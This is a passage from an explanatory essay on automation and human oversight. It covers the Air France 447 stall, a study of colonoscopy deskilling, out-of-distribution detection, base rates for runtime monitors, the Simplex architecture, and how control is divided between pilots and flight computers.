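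An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. This aircraft was not yet close to a stall. The procedure for unreliable speed readings was to hold a known pitch and engine power, which in level cruise would have meant changing very little. Instead, the co-pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed.

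Usable speed readings came back within about a minute. By then the stall warning had started, and it went on for 54 seconds. The co-pilot mostly kept pulling back on the stick. The captain returned just over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. He had to work out what was happening from two confused colleagues and readings that seemed to make no sense.

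The stall warning made this harder. Its computers ignored the angle of the airflow when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped during the worst of the stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to bring the problem back. Rejecting readings at very low speeds is sensible on a runway, but this aircraft's measured speed fell that low in flight.

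Nobody in the cockpit clearly identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The co-pilots were awake and had been discussing the weather, so inattention explains little. They had good reason to distrust the display and no clear message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director, a guide on the display that shows what pitch to fly, disappeared and returned several times, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had practised hand-flying at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. Pilots on long flights use the autopilot for nearly all the cruise, so they had little chance to learn this at work.

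The manufacturer knew before the accident that the probes could ice up and had written a procedure for it, although some people cite the accident as a case of automation meeting something its designers had not foreseen. The pilots were the fallback for an anticipated fault, and for the first minute a machine that simply held pitch and power would probably have done better. The BEA also reviewed 13 earlier losses of speed readings on similar aircraft. All of those crews kept control, though few followed the procedure exactly, so a sudden takeover at altitude does not usually end in disaster.

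### Doctors after three months with AI

The co-pilots may never have had the relevant skill. To find out whether automation makes people lose a skill, researchers need to measure their performance before and after they start using it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) attempted this for colonoscopy in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four centres had introduced AI that marked suspicious areas on the screen, but they still did many examinations without it.

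Nineteen experienced doctors performed the unassisted examinations. The researchers compared those from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

| Unassisted examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the AI arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. A real fall of this size would be serious, because a missed adenoma may grow into a cancer. The result held after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and some other differences.

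The study was observational, so something else, such as workload, may have changed when the AI arrived. The centres carried out about 1,380 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not cover. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes thousands of examinations to build. Doctors might instead have come to rely on the marks on the screen and searched less actively when there were none, a change of habit that might reverse quickly.

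The study did not compare patients' overall outcomes with and without the technology either. In many randomised trials, doctors find more adenomas with AI assistance, so patients at a centre that always uses it could be better off even if doctors' unassisted skill declines. The loss of skill matters when the AI is unavailable or misses an unusual growth, because patients then depend on what the doctor can find unaided.

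### Do the remedies work?

If the trouble is poor feedback, designers could show people more of what the automation is doing and why. Researchers call this transparency. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched more than 20 years of transparency research and found 17 experiments that met their criteria.

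The benefit of transparency depends on what people have to do. When automation proposed a plan and people had to accept or reject it, transparency tended to help them tell good proposals from bad ones, without adding to their workload. It also tended to help people who supervised automation and sometimes operated it by hand. The evidence was unclear for people who only monitored automation, the role in which they are most likely to be out of the loop, and hardly any experiments on this role measured performance.

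Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task. Three of the others, by Skraaning and Jamieson, used licensed nuclear operators. Showing automatic activity next to the equipment concerned helped the operators respond faster and detect more problems. In one experiment, awareness improved when spoken messages explained what had failed and why, but not when they only described what the equipment was doing.

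In the last of the three experiments, an automated agent ran much of the plant, and some operators had separate screens showing its activities. Those operators detected fewer deviations in the plant than operators without the screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the screens drew attention away from the process.

Transparency is also limited, particularly in unanticipated conditions, because a system can display only the facts and reasons that its model contains. The oven's controller could show "door closed, therefore nobody inside", which might prompt a colleague to question the assumption, but it could not show her the toolbox, because the toolbox was not in its model.

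Practice is the natural remedy for lost skill. The driving studies suggest that even one earlier takeover makes the next one faster, though this may be partly because the second event in an experiment usually resembles the first, and people who have just been surprised expect another surprise. The airline simulator results suggest that pilots should practise the mental work of flying, such as keeping track of position and recognising failed instruments, as well as handling the controls. Air France's co-pilots needed to practise a known procedure at an altitude where the aircraft handles differently, and a simulator could have provided much of that practice.

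Bainbridge pointed out that "unknown faults cannot be simulated" and concluded that training for them should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Testing whether this works is hard because the test would need a fault that neither the trainers nor the trainees expected.

Another approach is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored intermediate levels, in which the person and the computer share a task, as a way to keep people involved. Awareness and workload both tended to rise with the degree of automation, which did not fit the simple pattern. The 2014 meta-analysis found no level at which people got the benefits without the costs. It recommended only that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if returning to manual control is a serious concern. Few experiments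 support drawing the line there, so this is a sensible precaution more than an established rule.

Adaptive automation would shift work between the person and the machine during operation. In an experiment published in 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues had people do an automated monitoring task manually for ten minutes partway through a session. Afterwards, these people noticed more of the automation's failures than people whose task had stayed automated throughout. A designer could schedule such periods, but a system might also respond to the operator's state, for example by giving a bored operator more to do.

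Griffiths and colleagues tested whether an operator's state predicts a poor takeover. Every three minutes they paused the air traffic task and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 when a student rated their workload one point above their own average, and by a factor of 1.40 when they rated their fatigue one point above it. So people could become less ready if work is returned to them at the wrong moment, but taking work away could also make them slower to respond when the automation fails.

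The results for trust are less consistent. In the same team's 2022 study of a similar task, a rise in a student's trust predicted a slower response, particularly among students who already trusted the system more than most. In the 2025 experiment, a rise in trust predicted that students would resolve more of the missed conflicts, and had no effect on their speed. The first study would support a system that hands work back whenever trust rises, but the second suggests that such a system might intervene just when people are doing well.

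## Can a system detect that it has left the conditions it was built for?

The Air France co-pilots at least knew when they had to take over, because the autopilot disconnected. Any planned takeover needs a signal of this kind. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that the safety case for aircraft electronics currently relies on automated functions handing authority to a human.

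The walk-in oven gave no signal when the technician pulled the door shut, because a closed door was an ordinary reading. Other systems have the same difficulty, because they must detect that they are outside their environment model using sensors and software that engineers chose with that model in mind. Engineers have several ways to make a system check for this, but each catches only some unanticipated conditions.

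### Limits and assumptions that somebody wrote down

The most direct method is to compare sensor readings with the limits of the operational design domain. If a delivery drone's domain excludes winds above 12 metres per second and its gauge reads 15, it lands. This works for every departure that the designers listed and equipped the machine to measure, as long as the machine then responds properly.

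On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, then carried on at a lower speed. That day Waymo narrowed the operating domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on predicting where floods will happen, so it would not keep a car away from a burst water main on a dry day.

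A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether stated limits or assumptions still hold. Kang, in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, proposes that engineers first list how the environment might deviate from each assumption, using guide words from hazard analysis such as MORE and NOT. If the assumption is that a network delivers messages in 50 milliseconds on average, engineers can use MORE to consider a slower network and NOT to consider one that fails to deliver them. The oven's engineers assumed that the door stays open while anyone is inside, and applying NOT to that assumption leads to the case where someone closes the door from the inside. The method could have uncovered the omission quickly, but only if somebody had written the assumption down.

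During operation, Kang's monitor compares events with the list. A listed deviation triggers its own response, such as starting spare computers when part of a network fails. Any other deviation triggers a general fail-safe, such as an orderly shutdown. The monitor can therefore respond to conditions nobody thought of, but only if they change something it measures. It would not have helped the technician in the oven, whose presence changed none of the readings.

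### Inputs unlike the training data

Engineers who train a neural network on examples may never write down the conditions it can handle, but they can measure how much a new input differs from the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is the input's distance from the average training example, scaled by how much the examples vary. For a single number, such as brightness, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training images have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an image with a brightness of 160 is four standard deviations away, and a detector with a threshold of three would flag it.

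This method can flag glare or smoke even if nobody listed them in advance, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. It may raise an alarm about a harmless new paint colour and miss a hazard that produces ordinary readings.

Theorists have tried to establish when such detection can work at all. In the usual formulation, a detector learns only from examples of an inside distribution $D_{\text{in}}$. It then has to classify inputs drawn from the mixture

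$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{out}},$$

where $D_{\text{out}}$ is a distribution it has never sampled and α is the share of inputs that come from it. If the two distributions overlap, some errors are unavoidable. The oven is an extreme case, since an empty oven and one with a technician inside can produce identical readings, and no amount of data or computing power will separate them.

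Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection can be unlearnable even when the training distribution does not overlap with the distribution of outside inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened that result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and without further assumptions a detector cannot tell whether a new input in a gap comes from the training distribution or from outside it.

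Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection can work when every outside input is more than some distance τ from every possible inside input. A detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. It will never accept an outside input, and its false alarms will become rarer as it collects more examples. If the inside region also has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

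However, somebody has to supply τ, which is an assumption about how different the unanticipated conditions will be. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data happen to have convenient properties like this. People choose the "outside" images in those tests, so a good score, like a good SAGAT score, concerns only conditions that an experimenter thought of. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

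### A second sensor

Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault in one of them without a list of conditions or a set of training examples. A comparison of this kind disconnected the autopilot on Air France 447. If ice had blocked all the airspeed probes in the same way, their wrong readings might have agreed, and the comparison would have revealed nothing. A second door sensor on the oven would not help either, because both sensors would correctly read "closed". Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a camera inside the oven, is more useful.

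A system can compare the outputs of several neural networks. They may disagree about a strange input, which is a useful warning, but networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake.

In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviews nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a driver must supervise. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, such as glare, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

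Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has said that a newer way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

The investigation is still open. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for everything related to a document titled "Radar Saves Us". Radar does not depend on visible light, so glare would not normally impair it and the cameras together. But radar has weaknesses of its own, and the document's title does not show that radar would have prevented these crashes.

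The letter also asks which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla can answer only for conditions it has tested or thought about. Other questions concern timing, including how long the software takes to recognise a problem and then to alert the driver. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 90 metres while a driver takes three seconds to respond. If the software took one second for each of its two steps, the car would travel another 60 metres.

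### When should a machine ask for help?

A system that can estimate its own chance of being wrong could ask a person before making a mistake. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the standard rule for this in the 1950s. Let a correct decision cost nothing, a wrong one cost 1 and asking a person cost c. If the machine decides by itself, its expected cost is its chance of error. For an input x with possible answers y, the machine should therefore pass the case on when

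$$1 - \max_y \hat P(y \mid x) > c,$$

where $\hat P$ is its estimate of the probability that each answer is right. If a mistake costs £10,000 and asking costs £50, then c is 0.005, and the machine should ask whenever it estimates its chance of error at more than half a percent.

Chow's rule treats the cost of asking as fixed, but people also make mistakes, and they make more on some cases than others. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which a machine also learns from past cases how well people do. In its simplest form, the machine defers when

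$$\hat P(\text{machine wrong} \mid x) > \hat P(\text{person wrong} \mid x) + c.$$

A scan can be assigned to a machine or a doctor, depending on which is less likely to misread it. If the machine has a 10 percent chance of misreading a blurred scan and the doctor has a 30 percent chance, the scan stays with the machine. If the chances are 6 percent and 1 percent, it goes to the doctor. A robotaxi could in principle use the same rule to decide when to ask remote staff for help.

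Both rules are only as good as their probability estimates, which come from past data. Suppose the oven's engineers add a heat camera and train a program on readings x between −2 and 2, with higher readings when the oven is empty. The program estimates the probability that nobody is inside as

$$\hat P(\text{empty} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

At x = 2, a familiar reading, the estimated chance of error is about 1.8 percent. With c at 0.005, the program asks someone to look. If somebody then leaves a cold metal sheet in front of the camera, the reading jumps to 10, which is unlike anything in the program's training data. The formula gives a chance of error of about two in a billion, so the program switches the heating on without asking.

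An out-of-distribution check placed before Chow's rule would catch this reading, but it would pass a reading of 1.9 from a slightly warmer sheet. Chow's rule would happen to refer that case to a person, though its estimate would have nothing to do with metal sheets. Learning to defer has a further problem in unanticipated conditions, because there are no past cases to show how well people will do. A person's record on routine cases may be a poor guide, particularly if they have spent months watching automation that worked.

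### One alarm in a hundred

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose one trip segment in 10,000 takes a car outside its domain, and a monitor detects 99 percent of these segments but gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. On average, a million segments would produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
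|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| All segments | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about one in a hundred.

A driver who covers 100 segments a day would hear an alarm about once a day, and a genuine one about once every hundred days. The monitor would miss a real departure only about once in 27 years. Most of the remaining risk would come from the driver, who would learn to assume that nothing is wrong because about 99 percent of the alarms would be false.

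Ignoring the alarms could still be a bad policy. An alarm raises the probability of being outside the domain from one in 10,000 to about one in a hundred, which easily justifies a careful look at the road. It would also justify pulling over if ignoring a genuine alarm did more than about a hundred times as much harm as stopping unnecessarily. But the driver experiences the unnecessary stops every day and may never experience the accident they prevent. A designer can help by making the first response less disruptive, for instance by having the car slow gently and ask the driver to check one specific thing.

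For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. Two monitors could come close to this if the system gave an alarm only when both detected a problem. If each monitor had a 99 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, together they would produce about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones per million segments. This works only if their errors are independent, but two monitors that use the same camera may both fail in the same glare.

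The assumed share of segments outside the domain, one in 10,000, is a guess. Fang and colleagues point out that training data contain no information about this share, which could be almost anything. With the same monitor, half the alarms would be correct if the share were one in a hundred, but only about one alarm in 10,000 would be if it were one in a million. The 99 percent detection rate is equally uncertain for unanticipated conditions, because engineers can measure it only on conditions they have thought to test.

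### Robot monitors in 2026

Recent work on robots shows some of what runtime monitors can detect. Many of these robots use a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, assumes that such networks will inevitably meet unfamiliar conditions. It describes a monitor, Sentinel, that checks for two kinds of failure. When the robot behaves erratically, its successive plans become inconsistent with each other, which a statistical test can detect. When the robot does the wrong thing without behaving erratically, its plans may remain consistent, so a second model uses video to assess whether the task is progressing.

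Researchers often score monitors by balanced accuracy, which *ReAP* (2026) defines as the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successes for which it raises no alarm. A coin toss scores 0.5. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used five standard out-of-distribution detectors as baselines for predicting one robot policy's failures. They scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on familiar tasks and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new ones. The scores were low partly because these detectors flag unfamiliar inputs, and the robot often failed at tasks it had trained on.

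Models that judge video directly are not reliable either. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, report that the best of 13 such detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in judging whether a robot had succeeded. They also cite an analysis of failed runs in which, about a quarter of the time, the success test required something that the robot's instructions did not mention or that contradicted them. A monitor built on such a test would have the same requirement gap.

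The best results are much better. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that reads a network's internal activity. In simulation, it caught 99 percent of failures with 3 percent false alarms, compared with 95 percent and 6 percent for the monitor it was tested against. It typically raised the alarm ten control steps after a failure began, while the other monitor took 25. A ten-step delay may be short enough to stop a robot that has dropped a cup from making things worse, but a car may need the warning before anything has gone wrong.

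Lowering a monitor's threshold makes it respond sooner but also causes more false alarms. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) therefore treats monitor design as a trade-off between the false-alarm rate and the average time to detect a failure.

An operator can't judge from any of these scores how far to trust an alarm. The car monitor in the base-rate example has a balanced accuracy of 0.99, yet 99 percent of its alarms are false. This problem hardly appears in the laboratory because robots fail so often there. The policy in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* succeeded only 40 percent of the time. If a monitor caught 77 percent of the policy's failures and gave false alarms on 23 percent of its successes, 83 percent of the alarms would be correct. If the robot improved until it succeeded 99 percent of the time, only about 3 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Improving the automation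 therefore makes its warnings less believable, which adds another irony to Bainbridge's list.

The tests are also far too small to establish the low false-alarm rates needed when the conditions to be detected are rare. The simulated test with the 99 percent result included 88 successful runs. Even if a monitor gave no false alarms in 88 runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 runs without a false alarm.

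### A simple controller behind a complex one

A monitor's signal can go to another machine instead of a person. In the Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system and a decision module checks the controller's next action. If the system is getting too close to danger, the module hands control to a simple safety controller that engineers have formally verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which backs up fighter pilots by stopping their aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

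Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the safety controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one, because it cannot stop in time. The module has to switch while the state is still recoverable.

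The car in the earlier stopping-distance example needs 64 metres to brake from 30 metres per second. If the module checks every tenth of a second, and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared between checks, the car could travel 3 metres before the next check and then need almost 66 metres to stop. So the module should switch whenever an obstacle is less than about 69 metres away.

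This calculation doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. The car would still stop if the controller had a bug, or if it used a neural network that received an input unlike anything in its training data. Simplex therefore protects against unanticipated behaviour by the controller, much as Moon and Varshney's containment does for AI agents.

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee requires the system to start in a recoverable state, and the safety controller and decision module to run correctly. The decision module also needs accurate readings and a correct model of how the system will respond. On an icy road, the car might brake only half as hard and need 129 metres to stop. The module would switch at 69 metres, as the engineers intended, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 20 metres per second (74 kilometres an hour). If glare hid the obstacle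 from the sensors, the module would not switch at all.

The engineers could always assume an icy road, but the module would then have to step in at about 134 metres, often unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for switching rules that engineers calculate in advance. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the mathematics behind the rule, and a restrictive rule makes the system overcautious. Other designs do the calculation during operation. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), software predicts the positions a vehicle could reach and switches to the safety controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. The prediction uses current information but still needs a model of the vehicle and a sensor that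 detects the obstacle.

Control also has to return to the complex controller eventually. If it returns too early, the system may switch back and forth and become unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) addresses this by keeping the safety controller in control for a minimum time so the system can settle.

Finally, Simplex needs a safe action that is simple enough to verify. A robot arm can usually stop, but an airliner in flight cannot, and no fixed manoeuvre would have landed Qantas 32. A protective rule can also prevent the right action, as the lock on the spoilers and reversers did at Warsaw. Whether the pilots should have been able to override it depends on who holds final authority.

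## How do designers divide control between automation and people?

The lock on the A320's spoilers resulted from function allocation, the design decision about how to divide tasks and authority between the machine and people.

The best-known method dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues published a report on the future of air traffic control. *The ironies of human factors* names training, design and automation as Fitts's three main remedies for unreliable human work. To guide decisions about automation, the report listed what people and machines each did better. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reprints the list, which amounts to this:

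| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
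| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list assigns each task to whoever does it better, so people would handle unanticipated conditions because improvisation and judgement are in their column. But the list does not show whether people will be ready to use those abilities. In their report, Fitts and his colleagues urged "great caution" in assuming that people could watch complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. They added that nobody could decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand.

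Anyone who applies the list to a real design also needs data on how well people and machines do a specific task in specific conditions. Inagaki quotes Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, saying that these data are mostly unavailable. Jamieson and Skraaning note that Fitts's own group had called for research to produce them. In 1962 Fitts described the list as "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Designers following two other traditional rules don't consider human abilities. In leftover allocation, they automate everything that engineers know how to automate and give people the rest, a practice Bainbridge criticised. In economic allocation, they automate a task only if that costs less than hiring someone to do it. Inagaki points out that under either rule, operators may be unsure whether a task is theirs or the machine's.

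### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list treats each task as belonging to either people or machines. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the control of undersea robots, described a scale of ways to share control between the two. Inagaki gives a later version of this scale.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
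| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A single system can be at different levels of automation for different parts of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An airliner's traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) automatically finds nearby aircraft and predicts their paths. If a collision looks likely, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. They have to fly the manoeuvre themselves and should start within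 five seconds, but they may ignore the advice if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 for both choosing the action and carrying it out.

Dividing the work this way draws attention to decisions that a designer could easily miss. For example, if an engine catches fire during takeoff, an airliner may delay its fire bell until it reaches a height such as 400 feet or some time has passed, so that the bell does not distract the pilots at the worst moment. This automates the timing of the warning, while the pilots still decide what to do about the fire.

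Inagaki argues that designers should sometimes automate more of the last stage. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a ground proximity warning by applying full power, but they forgot that the speed brakes were still out, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki thinks that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented this, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together. That sounds right, but the A320's designers might have found the landing at Warsaw just as hard to imagine.

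The levels and stages describe the options but don't show which one to choose. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed comparing designs mainly by their effects on workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by factors such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Their framework helps designers identify what to compare, but the evidence on those effects is too mixed to settle most choices. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

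### Automation changes the job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected comparing people with machines task by task, because automating part of a person's work changes the rest of it. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) An autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude relieves the pilot of doing so by hand, but someone now has to enter the right altitude, check that the autopilot has accepted it and notice if the autopilot stops holding it. A list of the pilot's old tasks would include none of these. Dekker and Woods thought designers should instead ask how people and automation can "get along together".

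Parasuraman and colleagues had already written that automation changes human activity and can create new coordination demands, so the two sides disagreed less than the title suggests. Engineers also still have to decide who does what, such as whether a computer or a pilot will move the spoilers, however well the two work together.

Designers can improve on a fixed division of control by letting it change during operation. Pilots usually steer by hand during takeoff, hand over both direction and altitude to automation in the cruise, and may take one of them back for the descent. But a transfer can also give people the hardest work at a bad moment. Inagaki describes a crew who have prepared for an automatic landing when a controller tells them that strong winds require them to use the same runway from the other end. Nothing has failed, but the new approach passes over mountains and has no equipment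 for automatic landing, so the pilots must fly it by hand under time pressure.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method based on how people and robots depend on each other. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the job cannot proceed without them. A blind person who uses a guide dog needs the dog to find a safe path. Using the dog creates another dependency, because the dog needs the person to decide where they are going. Other dependencies are "soft", meaning one party can do the job alone but would do it better with help. Designers can easily miss soft dependencies if they only ask who can do each task.

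To support both kinds, Johnson and colleagues ask for three properties. Each party should be able to see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability). In the walk-in oven, a stop button would provide directability, and a horn that sounds for 30 seconds before heating would add predictability by warning the technician in time to press the button. To include these features, the designer would only need to recognize that people near an oven may have information its controller lacks, not foresee that someone might shut the door from inside.

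Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 virtual robotics competition and placed first among 26 teams from eight countries. This is encouraging, but the teams differed in many other ways, and a simulated disaster does not show what happens after years of uneventful supervision.

*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues that describes allocation as a search among alternatives, each with trade-offs. Simple arithmetic is useful for weighing a supervisor's help against the supervisor's mistakes.

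### When does a supervisor do more good than harm?

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and automation by comparing their expected values. Their method needs the probability of a failure, the chances that each will miss one or raise a false alarm, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. The inequality below is a simplification based on this idea, not their own formula.

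Suppose a system meets conditions outside its model at a rate of $q$ per hour. In such a condition, the automation fails with probability $f_a$ if left alone, and a supervising person fails with probability $f_h$. The person also sometimes intervenes in normal conditions when the automation was doing fine, and causes harm at a rate of $m$ per hour. If every failure does equal harm and the person costs nothing to employ, supervision pays when

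$$q f_a > q f_h + m, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q\,(f_a - f_h) > m.$$

The left side of the second version is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the harm the person adds.

Let $q = 0.0001$, $f_a = 0.9$ and $m = 0.00001$. The table gives the expected number of harmful events in a million hours for two supervisors, one with $f_h = 0.5$ and the other with $f_h = 0.85$. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

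| Harmful events per million hours | Automation alone | Supervisor who fails half the time | Supervisor who fails 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conditions outside the model | 90 | 50 | 85 |
| From harmful interventions | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 95 |

The second supervisor handles unanticipated conditions better than the automation does, but the system would still be safer without that supervisor. With these figures, supervision no longer improves safety once $f_h$ reaches 0.8. For people who have watched a reliable machine for months, $f_h$ may well be closer to 0.85 than to 0.5.

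Improving the model also shifts the balance. If conditions outside it become ten times rarer, the better supervisor prevents only four harmful events in a million hours but still causes ten, unless harmful interventions become rarer too. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes driverless trains as a success of automation in a well-described and controlled environment. Fencing off the track reduces $q$.

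Equal harm is a strong assumption. If failures outside the model typically do five times as much damage as mistaken interventions, the left side of the inequality grows fivefold, and even the weaker supervisor is worth having. The largest difficulty is that nobody can measure $q$ or $f_h$ in advance for conditions nobody has listed. Engineers can estimate $m$ from records of normal operation, so a decision based only on measured quantities would count the harm people do but omit much of the good.

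Designers can also change $m$ and $f_h$ by restricting what the person can do. A lock like the one on the A320's spoilers lowers $m$, but it raises $f_h$ if the blocked action is sometimes the right one.

### Hard limits and pilot override

Airbus and Boeing have traditionally divided control differently. On an A320 with its flight controls working normally, the computers will not let a pilot bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g (2.5 times normal gravity) or stall the aircraft, however far they move the stick. This is called flight-envelope protection. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go beyond it.

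A hard limit helps in an emergency because the pilot doesn't have to find the limit by feel. To avoid a hill, an A320 pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of a stall. US Airways flight 1549 had this protection over the Hudson, but American investigators found that the same system weakened the captain's last nose-up commands before the aircraft touched the water.

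People who favour letting pilots override automatic limits often mention a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered at about 5 g, which bent the wings and tore parts off the tail, but they landed safely. The case shows that an aircraft can survive exceeding a 2.5 g limit, but not that exceeding it was necessary, because nobody can repeat the dive with the limit in place.

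Protection can also act on false information. On Qantas flight 72 in October 2008, a faulty unit sent brief spikes in the reading for angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The A330's computers could filter out such spikes, but the designers had not allowed for two about 1.2 seconds apart. The computers pushed the nose down sharply, and at least 119 people were injured. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond immediately.

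The cases suggest that a hard limit is most useful when the aircraft's condition is easy to measure and the pilot has little time, and that an override is most useful when the measurement may be wrong. Comparing the two manufacturers' accident rates would not settle which policy is better, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes and much else.

### When the machine outranks the person

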